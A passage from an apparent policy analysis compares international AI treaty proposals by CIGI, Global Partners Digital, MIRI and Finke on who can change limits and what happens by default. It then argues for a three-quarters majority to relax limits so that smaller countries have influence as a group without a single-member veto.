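| CIGI | Protocols that carry out broad aims | Members that want the protocol | The broad aims remain, without firm duties |
| Global Partners Digital | New red lines through the UN Dialogue | Governments taking part | Existing human-rights law still applies |
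| MIRI | New thresholds, amendments and council members | Mainly the council, at first the United States and China | The limits continue |
| Finke | Conditions for raising the limit | All members, or a chosen group of them | The limits end after five years, or seven if members extend them |

A smaller country would have the most leverage if the limits continued by default and its consent was needed to relax them. MIRI's draft has only the first feature and Finke's has only the second. If a treaty combined them, one stubborn member could keep useful AI from everyone long after it had become safe. Negotiators could reduce that risk by requiring a large majority, say three-quarters of the members, to relax the limits, which would give smaller countries influence as a group without giving each a veto.
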